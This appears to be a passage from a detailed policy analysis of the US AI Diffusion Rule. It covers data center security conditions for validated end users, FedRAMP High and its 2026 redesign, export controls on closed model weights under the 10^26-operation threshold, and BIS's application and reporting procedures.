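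Paragraph 9 made the operator responsible for keeping its chips from supporting military and intelligence bodies of arms-embargoed countries, weapons programs and other uses that export rules already prohibited, and human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. Paragraph 11 called for continuing checks on users. An operator would have failed these conditions if it rented chips to a shell company without asking who controlled it, and the company turned out to be a front for a Chinese military laboratory.

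But an ordinary Chinese company could still have been a customer. In paragraph 7, BIS expressly did not restrict renting chips for inference (running a finished model), and the training ban covered only runs large enough to produce a controlled model. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credited the VEU system with closing the loophole through which Chinese companies rented chips abroad. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, likewise said that BIS made approval conditional on not renting AI computing power to users in arms-embargoed countries. The numbered conditions did not go that far. One of BIS's 2024 examples, a cap on the computing power an operator supplied to countries of concern, could have been broader than those conditions.

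Under paragraph 8, an operator could keep controlled weights in a middle country only at a facility that was owned or operated by a company from the US or a listed ally and that satisfied paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. Paragraph 10 required a twice-yearly count of the chips at every site.

### The site and FedRAMP High

Paragraph 14, the longest of the security conditions, mainly required data centers to comply with SP 800-53 in a way consistent with FedRAMP High. SP 800-53 is a catalog of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP is the program through which US agencies vet commercial cloud services. Its High baseline consists of safeguards from the NIST catalog for systems whose failure or compromise would be catastrophic for the agency using them.

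Each safeguard, or control, is a specific practice, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins or testing backups. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 410 controls at High, compared with 323 at Moderate and 156 at Low. Access control accounts for 50 of the 410, according to *FedRAMP levels*, a guide by the compliance vendor Vanta. The assessor Schellman notes that High also sets stricter versions of many controls from the lower levels.

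BIS named nine further controls from the catalog, including attempts by hired testers to break into the building, a permanent security operations center, and round-the-clock guards at the entrances. Operators also had to treat model weights and secret training techniques as information needing the highest protection against theft, alteration and loss.

The physical requirements were partly very concrete:

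- no windows in the server core;
- a roving guard patrol at all hours, or sensors around the perimeter with a response within 15 minutes;
- compliance with three passages of the Defense Department's building standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence;
- hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering.

Some requirements in paragraph 14 were specific enough that an inspector could fail a site for having a window or a 20-minute response, but others left more to judgment. The operator had to base its security plan on an analysis of threats, weaknesses, probabilities and consequences, and it needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". A company can hide or disable chips, but it can't hold off the host country's police for long. The arrangement between the host government and the United States was probably better protection against seizure by that government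 than anything the operator could install.

An independent assessor had to attest to compliance with the NIST controls every year. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. Operators did not need their own FedRAMP authorization, so they did not have to find a US agency to sponsor them.

Public figures on the cost of FedRAMP are poor. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found in January 2024 that estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because companies and agencies counted different things. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) reports that 13 cloud providers spent a total of $12.4 million on initial accreditation, an average of about $950,000 each, with individual costs ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

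Federal Times reported an older, higher estimate from FedRAMP's then director. Four vendors had spent an average of $2.25 million: $1.1 million on engineering, $400,000 on documents, $500,000 on outside assessment and $250,000 on reviews and fixes. Monitoring cost another $1 million a year. None of these figures is specific to FedRAMP High or to AI data centers, and none includes guards or construction. BIS evidently thought a year was enough time to comply. That would have been optimistic for finished buildings whose walls had to be changed, since IAPS found security features simpler and cheaper to build in at the start than to add later.

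It is also unclear how many AI cloud providers could have met the standard quickly. According to Vanta, roughly 16% of listings on FedRAMP's marketplace are at the High level, but that figure covers all kinds of cloud services and does not separate out companies that rent AI chips. A High authorization for an American site would not by itself have covered a new site in Malaysia. But the company would at least have had trained staff, written procedures and an assessor it knew, all of which an operator that had never sold to the US government would have lacked.

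### The 2026 redesign of FedRAMP

BIS tied its conditions to FedRAMP, a program that another part of the government could change. FedRAMP made major changes in 2026, and its new rules became available on July 4. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, certification classes A to D replace the Low, Moderate and High levels. Existing certifications under the old system, Rev5, remain active until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* lists January 1, 2027 as the date the new rules become mandatory and June 11, 2027 as the end of new Rev5 applications.

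BIS would first have had difficulty matching the name High to one of the new FedRAMP classes. Class D is the highest class and the obvious successor, and *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult, matches the two. But Schellman points out that the new rules contain no explicit table of equivalents. The new certification route, 20x, was also not yet open at that level. FedScoop reported that a Class D pilot would come between October 2026 and March 2027.

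Many NIST controls leave values blank, such as the number of failed logins that should lock an account. FedRAMP has also stopped filling in most of these for cloud companies and now expects them to choose their own. According to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, providers define and justify their own security methods under the new approach.

That can work for a company selling to US agencies, because an agency that finds the company's choices too lax can buy elsewhere. A foreign data center operator under the VEU program would have had no such customer. It would have had a reason to pick the cheapest value its assessor would accept, and only BIS could have objected.

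BIS referred to FedRAMP High without specifying a version or date, so it could have held operators to the old baseline, which FedRAMP was retiring, or adopted the new one with its looser settings. The nine added controls and the building requirements would have applied either way, because BIS had written them into paragraph 14 separately. BIS would have needed to revisit the rule on assessors, because the number of firms with experience certifying at "High" would eventually have stopped growing.

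The problem was never tested because BIS was not enforcing the conditions. They were still in the regulations in late August 2026, weeks after FedRAMP had renamed its levels.

### Weights, staff and shipments

Paragraph 15 covered attacks on AI systems. BIS required operators to follow all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an otherwise advisory information sheet from the National Security Agency, along with related goals from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Operators also had to keep logs of how customers used their systems, including fine-tuning tools.

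If a site held controlled weights, the operator had to store them on devices that no other organization used. It then had to examine every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, decide what rate of outgoing data each one needed, and cap it at that rate. If the weights could leak through an interface within six months at that rate, the operator had to restrict the interface to a narrow set of commands and secure it against extraction.

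A rough calculation shows how low that threshold is. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so one terabyte of weights would leave at

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A chatbot serving 10,000 people at once, at 200 bytes of text per second each, sends out 2 million bytes per second, or a terabyte in about six days. Any large commercial service would therefore have exceeded the threshold. The rate limit would have been a weak defense for such a service, whose security would have depended on an interface that could return answers but not files. The limit was more useful on administrators' connections, because administrators seldom need to send much data out. An operator that let engineers copy files freely from the weight servers would have failed to meet the security conditions.

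Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and a program against insider threats that followed CISA's guide. BIS barred anyone on a US sanctions list from entering the building without an escort. The same bar applied to anyone who had worked for a blacklisted company, or for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for any other company from those countries needed extra vetting.

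The strict exclusions were based on employment, not nationality. A Malaysian engineer who had once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, could not pass, but a Chinese citizen who had worked only for American companies could. Read literally, the exclusions also covered a former teacher at a Chinese state school. The rule was less clear about remote workers. A system administrator working from another city needed vetting under the general plan, but BIS applied the strict exclusions only to unescorted physical access, even though such an administrator may be better placed than a guard to copy model weights.

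The two supply chain paragraphs covered the shipping and disposal of chips. Under paragraph 16, the operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a shipping plan with vetted carriers, a record of who held the chips at each stage, protection against tampering and an inspection on arrival. The operator had 30 days to report a theft or loss. Paragraph 17 required a verifiable way to wipe and dispose of old chips. A company that gave retired H100s to a scrap dealer and kept no proof of their destruction would have failed this requirement, since the dealer could resell them.

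### Universal and National VEUs compared

Both kinds of VEU had to meet nearly all of these conditions. Only Universal VEUs had to stay within the percentage limits in paragraph 6 and give BIS 60 days' notice under paragraph 5 before moving chips between countries or building in a new country. BIS could then demand a license or add conditions for that country. Under paragraph 12, BIS could revoke a National VEU's status if either government ended the arrangement between the host country and the United States. BIS could also stop a Universal VEU from operating in that country.

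Paragraph 8 also meant that an Emirati National VEU running its own data center in Abu Dhabi could not store controlled weights there, because neither the center's owner nor its operator came from the US or a listed ally. An American Universal VEU could have stored them in a data center in the same city.

A violation could also have had wider consequences for a Universal VEU, because paragraph 19 allowed BIS to revoke status "on a national or global basis". A failure in Vietnam could therefore have led to a company losing its authorization for sites in Brazil and India. BIS did not specify how serious a failure had to be to justify revocation, and paragraph 11 required operators to report any unmet requirement. In practice BIS would have had to tolerate small lapses, since few companies comply fully with 410 controls all year.

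### Which attackers the conditions would stop

The research institute RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably withstand. BIS did not say which level it was aiming for, so the right-hand column is an inference from the text of the conditions.

| RAND level | Attacker | Likely effect of the conditions |
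|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Would stop them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Would stop most, through the FedRAMP High controls |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Would probably stop many, through staff vetting, dedicated storage and output limits |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Would slow them, but not reliably stop them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Would not stop them |

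An operator that met every condition would thus have been at around SL3, though some measures, such as the military building standard, went further. That would have compared well with industry practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the low ratings for the two highest levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard that builds on the same NIST catalog, treats most controls in existing high-security baselines as necessary for SL5. It adds others that operators must plan years ahead, including special construction and hardware, and argues that companies must start now to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. Operators could not have completed that work in the year BIS allowed.

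The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why adding more ordinary controls would not be enough. NIST's catalog and similar standards were developed around office systems and conventional data centers, where defenders can monitor traffic crossing the network boundary. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between chips, too fast to inspect practically. Administrators control the machines through a separate management network, and an intruder there can reach the whole cluster. During training, the system also saves checkpoints, working copies of the model that a thief could take instead of the finished weights.

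BIS had partly addressed this by classing weights as highly sensitive and limiting what interfaces could send out. It did not mention checkpoints, management networks or side-channel attacks, in which a spy measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS considered today's AI hardware poorly defended against side-channel attacks.

### The burden on operators

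One complaint was that BIS asked too much of companies. Gibson Dunn called the criteria extensive and noted that they filled more than two pages of the Federal Register in small type. CSIS wrote that National VEU status came "at a considerable cost". An operator would have to consider its size, its compliance staff, its willingness to show trade secrets to the US government and the value of its business with China.

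BIS had answered a similar worry in 2024 by arguing that data centers would meet strict requirements once, up front, and spare their suppliers a series of individual licenses. This was a good answer for an Emirati company, which had needed licenses since 2023, but a poor one for the Polish company with plans near Warsaw, which had needed none before the AI Diffusion Rule.

The direct costs look modest compared with the price of the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, that company's 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, and FedRAMP's older average of $2.25 million is about 0.4% of that. But much of the expense is fixed, so it is a larger share of the cost of smaller projects. For 2,000 chips, just above the low-volume limit, the same sum is nearly 4% of the hardware cost, excluding guards and construction. Smaller operators have the better case against the conditions, because BIS applied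 the same list to a site with 2,000 chips as to one with 200,000.

Larger operators could not have met every condition by spending money either. A company whose parent had a research partnership with a Chinese military institute, or whose network ran on Huawei equipment, would have had to change its business first. BIS could fairly reply that this was the purpose of the conditions. Even with good security measures, an operator that depends on Chinese partners is more exposed to pressure from them.

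### The gap against states

Security researchers at IAPS judged that AI data centers were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers and that sites outside the West would be especially vulnerable. They also noted that foreign states often breach even high-security government systems. A FedRAMP High assessment would not have shown BIS whether a site could keep out Chinese intelligence.

How much this matters depends on what the site holds. The conditions look adequate against chip diversion. Chips are bulky and countable, and stealing thousands of them would leave empty racks, so guards, shipping records and regular counts are suitable defenses. The restrictions in paragraphs 7 and 8 would also have kept the model weights most worth a major state operation out of a typical National VEU. The worry is much better founded for Universal VEUs, because an American company could have put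 a leading closed model in a middle country behind defenses of roughly SL3.

BIS could have demanded SL5 for such sites, but few commercial services could operate that way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design that companies could build today with proven technology. It relies on strict separation between systems and on one-way data links. Because the design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. It would have been more practical to let Universal VEUs run weaker models in middle countries at about SL3 and keep the strongest ones in better-protected places until defenses improved.

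IAPS recommended a standard for AI data centers that would start with current best practice and rise in stages toward protection against attacks by states. In 2026, NIST published a draft guideline on AI data center security, SP 800-239. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, more than 16 months after the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Wiley noted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the final version could be written into government contracts, as earlier NIST standards have been.

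## Storing closed model weights abroad

The worry about foreign spies was greatest for sites holding the most advanced closed weights. BIS defined these weights in a new Commerce Control List entry, 4E091, the first US export control on model weights. The entry covered a model's "parameters", meaning any value learned during training, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). BIS required a license to send these weights to any country but never enforced the requirement, and it removed the entry in November 2026.

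Chip controls alone could not have stopped a foreign buyer from running a closed model once it had the weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. One terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, and a buyer could get 1,700 H100s a year under the low-volume exception. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the weights in about 13 minutes, with no customs inspection.

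In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated its earlier concerns about weapons and surveillance and, citing 2024 government assessments, added cyberattacks. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data might give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice they need to make a weapon.

### Which weights needed a license

A developer could find out where it stood by answering four questions:

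1. Did training take at least 10^26 operations? If not, 4E091 did not apply.
2. Are the weights unpublished? BIS did not control published weights, however large the model.
3. Did training take at least as many operations as a developer would need to match the most capable published model? If not, the weights were free of the control.
4. Where is the company that will hold the weights headquartered? A company from the US or a listed ally could usually rely on a license exception. Any other company needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse.

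Faegre Drinker notes that developers had to count later training, such as fine-tuning, as well as the initial run toward the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. They could leave out data collection and curation. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its initial training and 2 × 10^25 afterward would therefore have exceeded the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The third question is harder. Morrison Foerster summarized it as an exemption for closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. But the note reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, compares numbers of operations. If C is the number used to train the closed model, and N is the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, BIS controlled the closed weights only if

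C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ N

A closed model that outperforms every open model always meets the second condition, because its own training shows that C operations are enough. Morrison Foerster's summary and the wording of the note give different results when a developer uses computing power inefficiently. Suppose the best open model could be reproduced with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a company uses 4 × 10^26 to train a closed model that performs worse. The closed model's weights are exempt under the summary but still controlled under the note.

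To apply the test, a developer had to estimate N, which depends on training methods that other companies keep secret. It also had to rank models by "widely used benchmarks", and the ranking could change with the choice of benchmarks. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt, which would have been sensible if the model was close to the threshold.

### Which companies could hold them

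BIS put weights under the same license exception that let listed allies buy chips freely, but with different conditions. Both the site and the owner had to be in the US or a listed ally for chips to qualify. A company receiving weights had to be headquartered there, or have its ultimate parent there, but could store them anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Under the text in the eCFR, the storage site also had to meet the conditions on site security, AI systems and staff, whether or not it was an approved VEU.

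Read literally, this storage condition applied in Germany as well as in Malaysia, so an American developer without VEU status would have had to bring a rented site in Frankfurt up to FedRAMP High before copying a controlled model there. The VEU conditions required secure storage of controlled weights only at sites outside the US and the listed allies.

The ownership test was also ambiguous. A Paris company owned by an Emirati group would apparently have qualified under the wording of the exception, because its own headquarters was in a listed ally. But if it had applied for a license, BIS would have presumed denial because of its Emirati parent. BIS had closed this gap for chips by excluding any buyer with a parent outside the listed places, and it probably meant to do the same for weights.

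National Law Review describes a presumption of approval for license applications involving listed allies and a presumption of denial for all others. The regulation states only the presumption of denial. The difference would seldom have mattered, because most allied companies with a secure site could use the exception instead of applying for a license.

BIS asked for less paperwork on weights than on chips. Only hardware purchases required a signed certification from the buyer, which the seller had to send to BIS if the purchase was large. The twice-yearly reports from VEUs likewise counted chips. BIS could therefore have known how many H100s an American company had in Malaysia without knowing which models it stored there.

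Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Without an exemption, a lab in San Francisco would have needed a license for each foreign engineer who worked with its weights. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the US and listed allies, so the lab could give access to an Indian or Chinese citizen on its permanent staff. The exemption did not mention visiting researchers or short-term contractors.

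### Models trained abroad and the warning to cloud companies

BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States, using a new foreign direct product rule, the kind of provision that already covered chips made in Taiwan. If a foreign data center used advanced chips subject to US export rules to train a model that met the tests in 4E091, the model's weights also fell under US rules. BIS specified that this included foreign-made weights that were later fine-tuned or compressed.

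A French developer that trained such a model near Paris on Nvidia chips could have used the exception to copy it to its own secure site in Warsaw. It would have needed a US license to give the weights to a Polish bank, even though no American company took part in the deal. As written, the rule had BIS review such an application under the policy for chips, with its country allocations, instead of the one for weights. This was almost certainly a drafting mistake, because allocations in TPP make no sense for a file.

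In principle the provision also reached a Chinese developer using Nvidia chips in Shanghai. BIS would have had few ways to enforce it there.

Foreign companies could also train models inside the United States by renting chips from an American cloud company. If the US subsidiary of an Indian group rented a cluster in Virginia and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, neither the training nor the handover of the weights in Virginia would be an ordinary export. Copying the weights to Mumbai would require a license, which BIS would normally refuse.

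BIS dealt with this by adding red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead. The new red flag covered cloud providers helping to train a controlled model for a customer whose base or parent company was outside the US and the listed allies. BIS warned that a provider could aid a violation. It told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) warned that even handing over the weights within the United States could expose the provider to liability, depending on the facts.

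A provider could have recognized most such customers from their bills. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take 50,000 H100s about two months, and few customers rent on that scale. A customer could have split the work among several providers, though moving a half-trained model between clusters takes time and money. More seriously, the provider had to rely on the customer's answer about where it would keep the model. A customer that said Virginia could have moved the model abroad a month later, when the provider no longer controlled the file.

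Cloud companies with VEU status faced a stricter rule and needed BIS's permission for such training. As worded, the rule also covered their chips in the US. The red flag therefore mattered most for providers without VEU status, and for foreign groups that rented through a subsidiary headquartered in the US.

### Storing weights and serving answers

A person in Kuala Lumpur can use a model whose weights are stored in Oregon. The question is sent to Oregon, chips there compute an answer, and only text comes back. BIS expressly allowed VEUs to offer this kind of service and to rent out chips for inference. It said it would prohibit either one only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

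The restrictions applied when a company wanted to run its model in a middle country, because the chips that run a model need a copy of its weights. Speed is a fairly weak reason to do this. Kuala Lumpur is about 5,300 kilometers from Tokyo, and light in optical fiber covers the round trip in about 53 milliseconds. Real networks are slower, but the delay is still small compared with the seconds a model takes to write a long answer. A company could therefore have served much of Southeast Asia from Japan, a listed ally.

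Other reasons for storing weights abroad are stronger. A bank or ministry may have to keep its data inside the country, and a developer may find power and land cheaper there. A government may also want a model that keeps running if the United States cuts off access. An American-run site in Malaysia could have met the first two needs but would have done little to meet the third, because an American company would still hold the weights.

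### A US developer with its own site in Malaysia

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open model is as capable. The developer wants to run the model in its own data center near Kuala Lumpur. Copying the weights there is an export of a 4E091 item to a middle country, so the developer needs a license or an exception.

The license exception applies because the company receiving the weights is American, or a Malaysian subsidiary with an American parent, and Malaysia is not under an arms embargo. The developer doesn't have to apply to BIS for a license, but the data center must meet the security conditions.

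The chips would have needed a separate authorization. For a large site, the developer would have sought Universal VEU status. For a small one, the low-volume exception would have been enough, since a year's allowance of chips could hold up to 130 copies of a one-terabyte model in memory, though fewer in practice because the chips also use memory for other work. The small site would not have needed BIS's approval for either the chips or the weights.

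A developer that rented part of a building from a Malaysian landlord could still have used the exception, as long as the developer itself received the weights and the site met the conditions. If a Malaysian cloud company ran the servers, the exception might not have applied, because that company might have counted as the recipient. The rule was clearer for a developer with VEU status. A company from the US or a listed ally had to own or operate the facility, so a Malaysian-owned building operated by an American company would have met the requirement.

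The three security paragraphs were to apply eight months later than the licensing requirements. BIS repeated the later date in the VEU rule on storing weights, but the exception contains no date. A developer without VEU status therefore could not be sure whether, during those eight months, it could use a site that did not yet meet the security requirements.

### The same developer with a Malaysian customer

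If the developer instead licensed the same weights to a Malaysian telecom company to run in its own data center, the destination would be the same, but the recipient would be headquartered in Kuala Lumpur. The exception would therefore not apply, and BIS would review a license application with a presumption of denial.

Better security would not have changed this. The telecom company could have been a National VEU with 100,000 H100s and a perfect assessment, and BIS would still have presumed denial. Storing the weights in Germany would not have helped either, because BIS looked at who would hold them. The developer could have offered the company several other things:

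- access to the model through an interface, with the weights on American-run servers in Malaysia or elsewhere;
- fine-tuning on the company's own data, with the developer keeping the resulting weights;
- the weights of a smaller model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations;
- an open model, which the company could download without asking anyone.

A joint venture would have been harder to classify. If the American developer had controlled it, its ultimate parent would have been American and the exception could have applied. If the partners had held equal shares, they would have needed advice from BIS on whether the venture had an ultimate parent.

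BIS's preference for American holders makes sense if the main danger is that a company will pass the weights on or give in to pressure from its government. US authorities can prosecute an American company and seize its assets, but they have much less power over a Malaysian one. The preference is less convincing as a protection against theft, because a thief in Kuala Lumpur faces the same walls and network defenses whoever owns the building. If BIS had judged applications from National VEUs case by case, Malaysian companies would have had a reason to build to the highest standard. Under the rule, they could spend millions on security and get more chips for it, but they would still have had almost no chance of receiving the best closed models.

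### The exemption for open weights

BIS left published weights out of the control and stated at the end of its VEU conditions that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code. This is partly because US export regulations generally do not cover published software and technology. National Law Review gives this as the reason 4E091 excludes open weights. Morrison Foerster gives another reason, which is that open models were computationally smaller.

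The exemption for open weights also makes practical sense, because once a developer has put weights on a public website, anyone can copy them, including people in countries under arms embargoes. A license requirement would burden a law-abiding company in Malaysia without keeping the weights from anyone. The same reasoning supports the exemption for closed models that are no better than open ones. Open weights also serve BIS's aim of spreading useful AI abroad, and do so cheaply, since users can run them on their own hardware and adapt them to local languages.

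The main argument against the exemption is that BIS's stated fears apply at least as strongly to open models. Publishing a model that could help a non-expert make a chemical weapon does not make it safer. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. The developer cannot take back published weights, but if it runs a closed model on its own servers, it can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model.

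The exemption also meant that the American developer could lawfully have published its weights to the whole world, including the Chinese military, even though BIS would normally have refused it permission to send them to one vetted company in Kuala Lumpur. This was more an inconsistency in the rule than a likely way around it, because few developers would give away a valuable product to avoid a licensing requirement.

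The size of open models was a poor reason to exempt them permanently, because BIS set no upper limit on them and a developer could have published one trained with 10^27 operations. A strong open model would also have raised N, which would have freed some closed models from control. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened an American export rule by publishing a very capable model.

The exemption is easy to defend for weights that are already public, but harder to defend as advance permission for anything a developer may publish later. Export licensing is poorly suited to deciding what developers may publish, because it deals with particular recipients and destinations, and a public release has neither. A government worried about dangerous open models would do better to require tests before release.

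### The 10^26 threshold in 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes this to a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who credited rapid progress in training methods. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the post as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and relays a clarification that the figure includes training after the initial run. BIS also counted that later training, so the figure is comparable with its threshold.

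The rule would therefore not have covered most of that year's closed models from Anthropic, a leading developer. Some of these were more capable than any model on the market when BIS wrote the rule. Anthropic could have licensed their weights to a company in Abu Dhabi without an export license under 4E091, unless another export rule barred the company from receiving them.

Several other protections would also have stopped applying, because BIS had tied them to the same entry, 4E091. VEUs would not have had to keep these weights on dedicated devices or limit how fast data could leave. They could have trained such models in middle countries, and a cloud company would have had no red flag to consider when a foreign customer trained one. The general requirement to protect "advanced AI model weights" at the highest level would have remained, since BIS did not limit that phrase to 4E091.

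The largest models may still have been covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took fewer. Nesov assumed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and estimated that training methods introduced in 2026 were about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train a model as good as Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold, and another small improvement would bring it below.

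If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years. The table shows the result after two years for three assumed values of g. The last column gives the training time on the 1,700 H100s of the low-volume exception, at the same efficiency as before.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,700 H100s |
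|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 4.7 years |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7 weeks |

So better methods would have weakened the limits on chips as well as the control on weights. After a few years, a buyer too small for BIS to vet could have trained a model as capable as those the control was written to cover.

Efficiency gains have the opposite effect on the comparison with open models, because they reduce N, the number of operations needed to match the best published model. Once N falls below 10^26, the exemption based on it covers no models beyond those already below the fixed threshold.

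The number of operations used in training is also a poor measure of what the later stages achieve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs set common limits using measures such as pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test settings varied, so small differences may mean little. BIS's count included later training, which pretraining loss does not, but it gave every operation equal weight regardless of how much it added to the model's abilities.

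BIS expected to revise the threshold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the control would "initially" apply at 10^26 operations. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought many of the missed models back under control, along with weaker models from less efficient developers. BIS would then have had to keep lowering it as methods improved, each time covering more companies that posed little risk.

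BIS could instead have tested what models can do. Anthropic favors combining tests of a finished model's abilities with other evidence, including how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. It also favors giving outside evaluators access to the labs. BIS already used benchmarks to compare closed models with open ones, but only to release weights from control, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stayed outside 4E091 however well it scored.

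A capability test would have suited the export of weights, because the developer can test a finished model before copying it abroad. It would have worked badly for BIS's restrictions on training, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it. A cloud company in Malaysia can estimate a training run's operations in advance from the number of chips and days, so a threshold in operations is more practical for training, even if it needs frequent revision.

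## Proving compliance: application, reporting and inspection

BIS could enforce the limits on chips, customers and weights only if it knew whether operators were following them. It planned to check compliance through a long application, twice-yearly reports and inspections, and it could withdraw an operator's VEU status. BIS does not appear to have approved any data center as a VEU under either the 2024 or the 2025 rule, so nobody knows how well the process would have worked.

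### The application

An operator, or a supplier acting for it, applied in writing to BIS's Office of Exporter Services in Washington. *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what the application had to contain. Every VEU applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, identify the items it wanted by control number, and give the street address where it would use them. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting on-site reviews by US officials.

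Data center applicants also had to supply:

- a reason for needing each controlled item;
- the security measures at each site and the rules on employee access;
- plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff security and handling incidents;
- an account of the network and the companies providing services to it;
- an estimate of how much computing power each use would need;
- details of any business with blacklisted parties, or with governments and militaries in arms-embargoed countries.

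The estimate of computing power could have exposed an implausible plan before any chips shipped. If a Malaysian company had asked for 20,000 H100s to run a translation service for government offices, an engineer at the Energy Department could have worked out that the service needed far fewer.

In 2025 BIS required more information from National VEU applicants than from Universal ones. Only National VEU applicants still had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it. An American cloud company could therefore have become a Universal VEU without naming its customers. National VEU applicants also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, for example by using "ping times to nearby secure servers".

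### The vote and the host government

The committee that reviewed applications worked under rules from 2007, long before data centers were eligible. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, Commerce chaired the four-department committee, which needed a unanimous vote to admit a company but only a majority to remove one.

Any one of the four departments could thus have kept a company out, but expelling a company already admitted would have required three of them to agree. A department dissatisfied with the decision could have taken the matter to a higher interagency committee.

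The committee had 30 days to decide after its members received a complete application. The clock stopped whenever the committee asked the applicant for more information, so a difficult case could have taken much longer. The committee could also require a site visit before deciding. A rejected company could still apply for ordinary licenses.

An operator could not obtain the host government's assurances by itself. According to the Federal Register text of the 2024 rule, the host government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The talks could cover the country's export controls, its adherence to international export control agreements, and the safe use of the technology. BIS provided no standard text for the assurances in either rule, so even an operator with an excellent site could have waited indefinitely for the two governments to agree on wording.

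A successful applicant could show its approval letter to suppliers before BIS added the applicant to the public list in the regulations. A Universal VEU had to notify BIS of each new location 180 days before the first shipment there. If it gave notice of a site in Vietnam at the start of January, it could not have received chips there until about the end of June.

### No known approvals

BIS promised in 2024 to identify every approved data center by name and location in the regulations. Nixon Peabody noted that the list was empty when the program opened. The original version of the program lasted only about 15 weeks.

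The government prepared for approvals under the new version. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice dated January 29, gave exporters codes for declaring shipments to Universal and National VEUs in the electronic export filing system. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. There is no public sign that BIS sent any approval letters, though it could have sent one without making it public.

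### Reports and inspections

BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* sets out the reports that the 2024 program required. The 2025 version, reproduced by AGORA, required more detail about chips and less about how people used them.

| Subject | 2024 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held and dates received | Twice a year | Twice a year, plus a separate twice-yearly count by facility |
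| Customers | List from every operator | List from National VEUs only |
| Use of computing power | Description for the site and for each customer | No regular report |
| Outside security assessment | Not specified | Every year |

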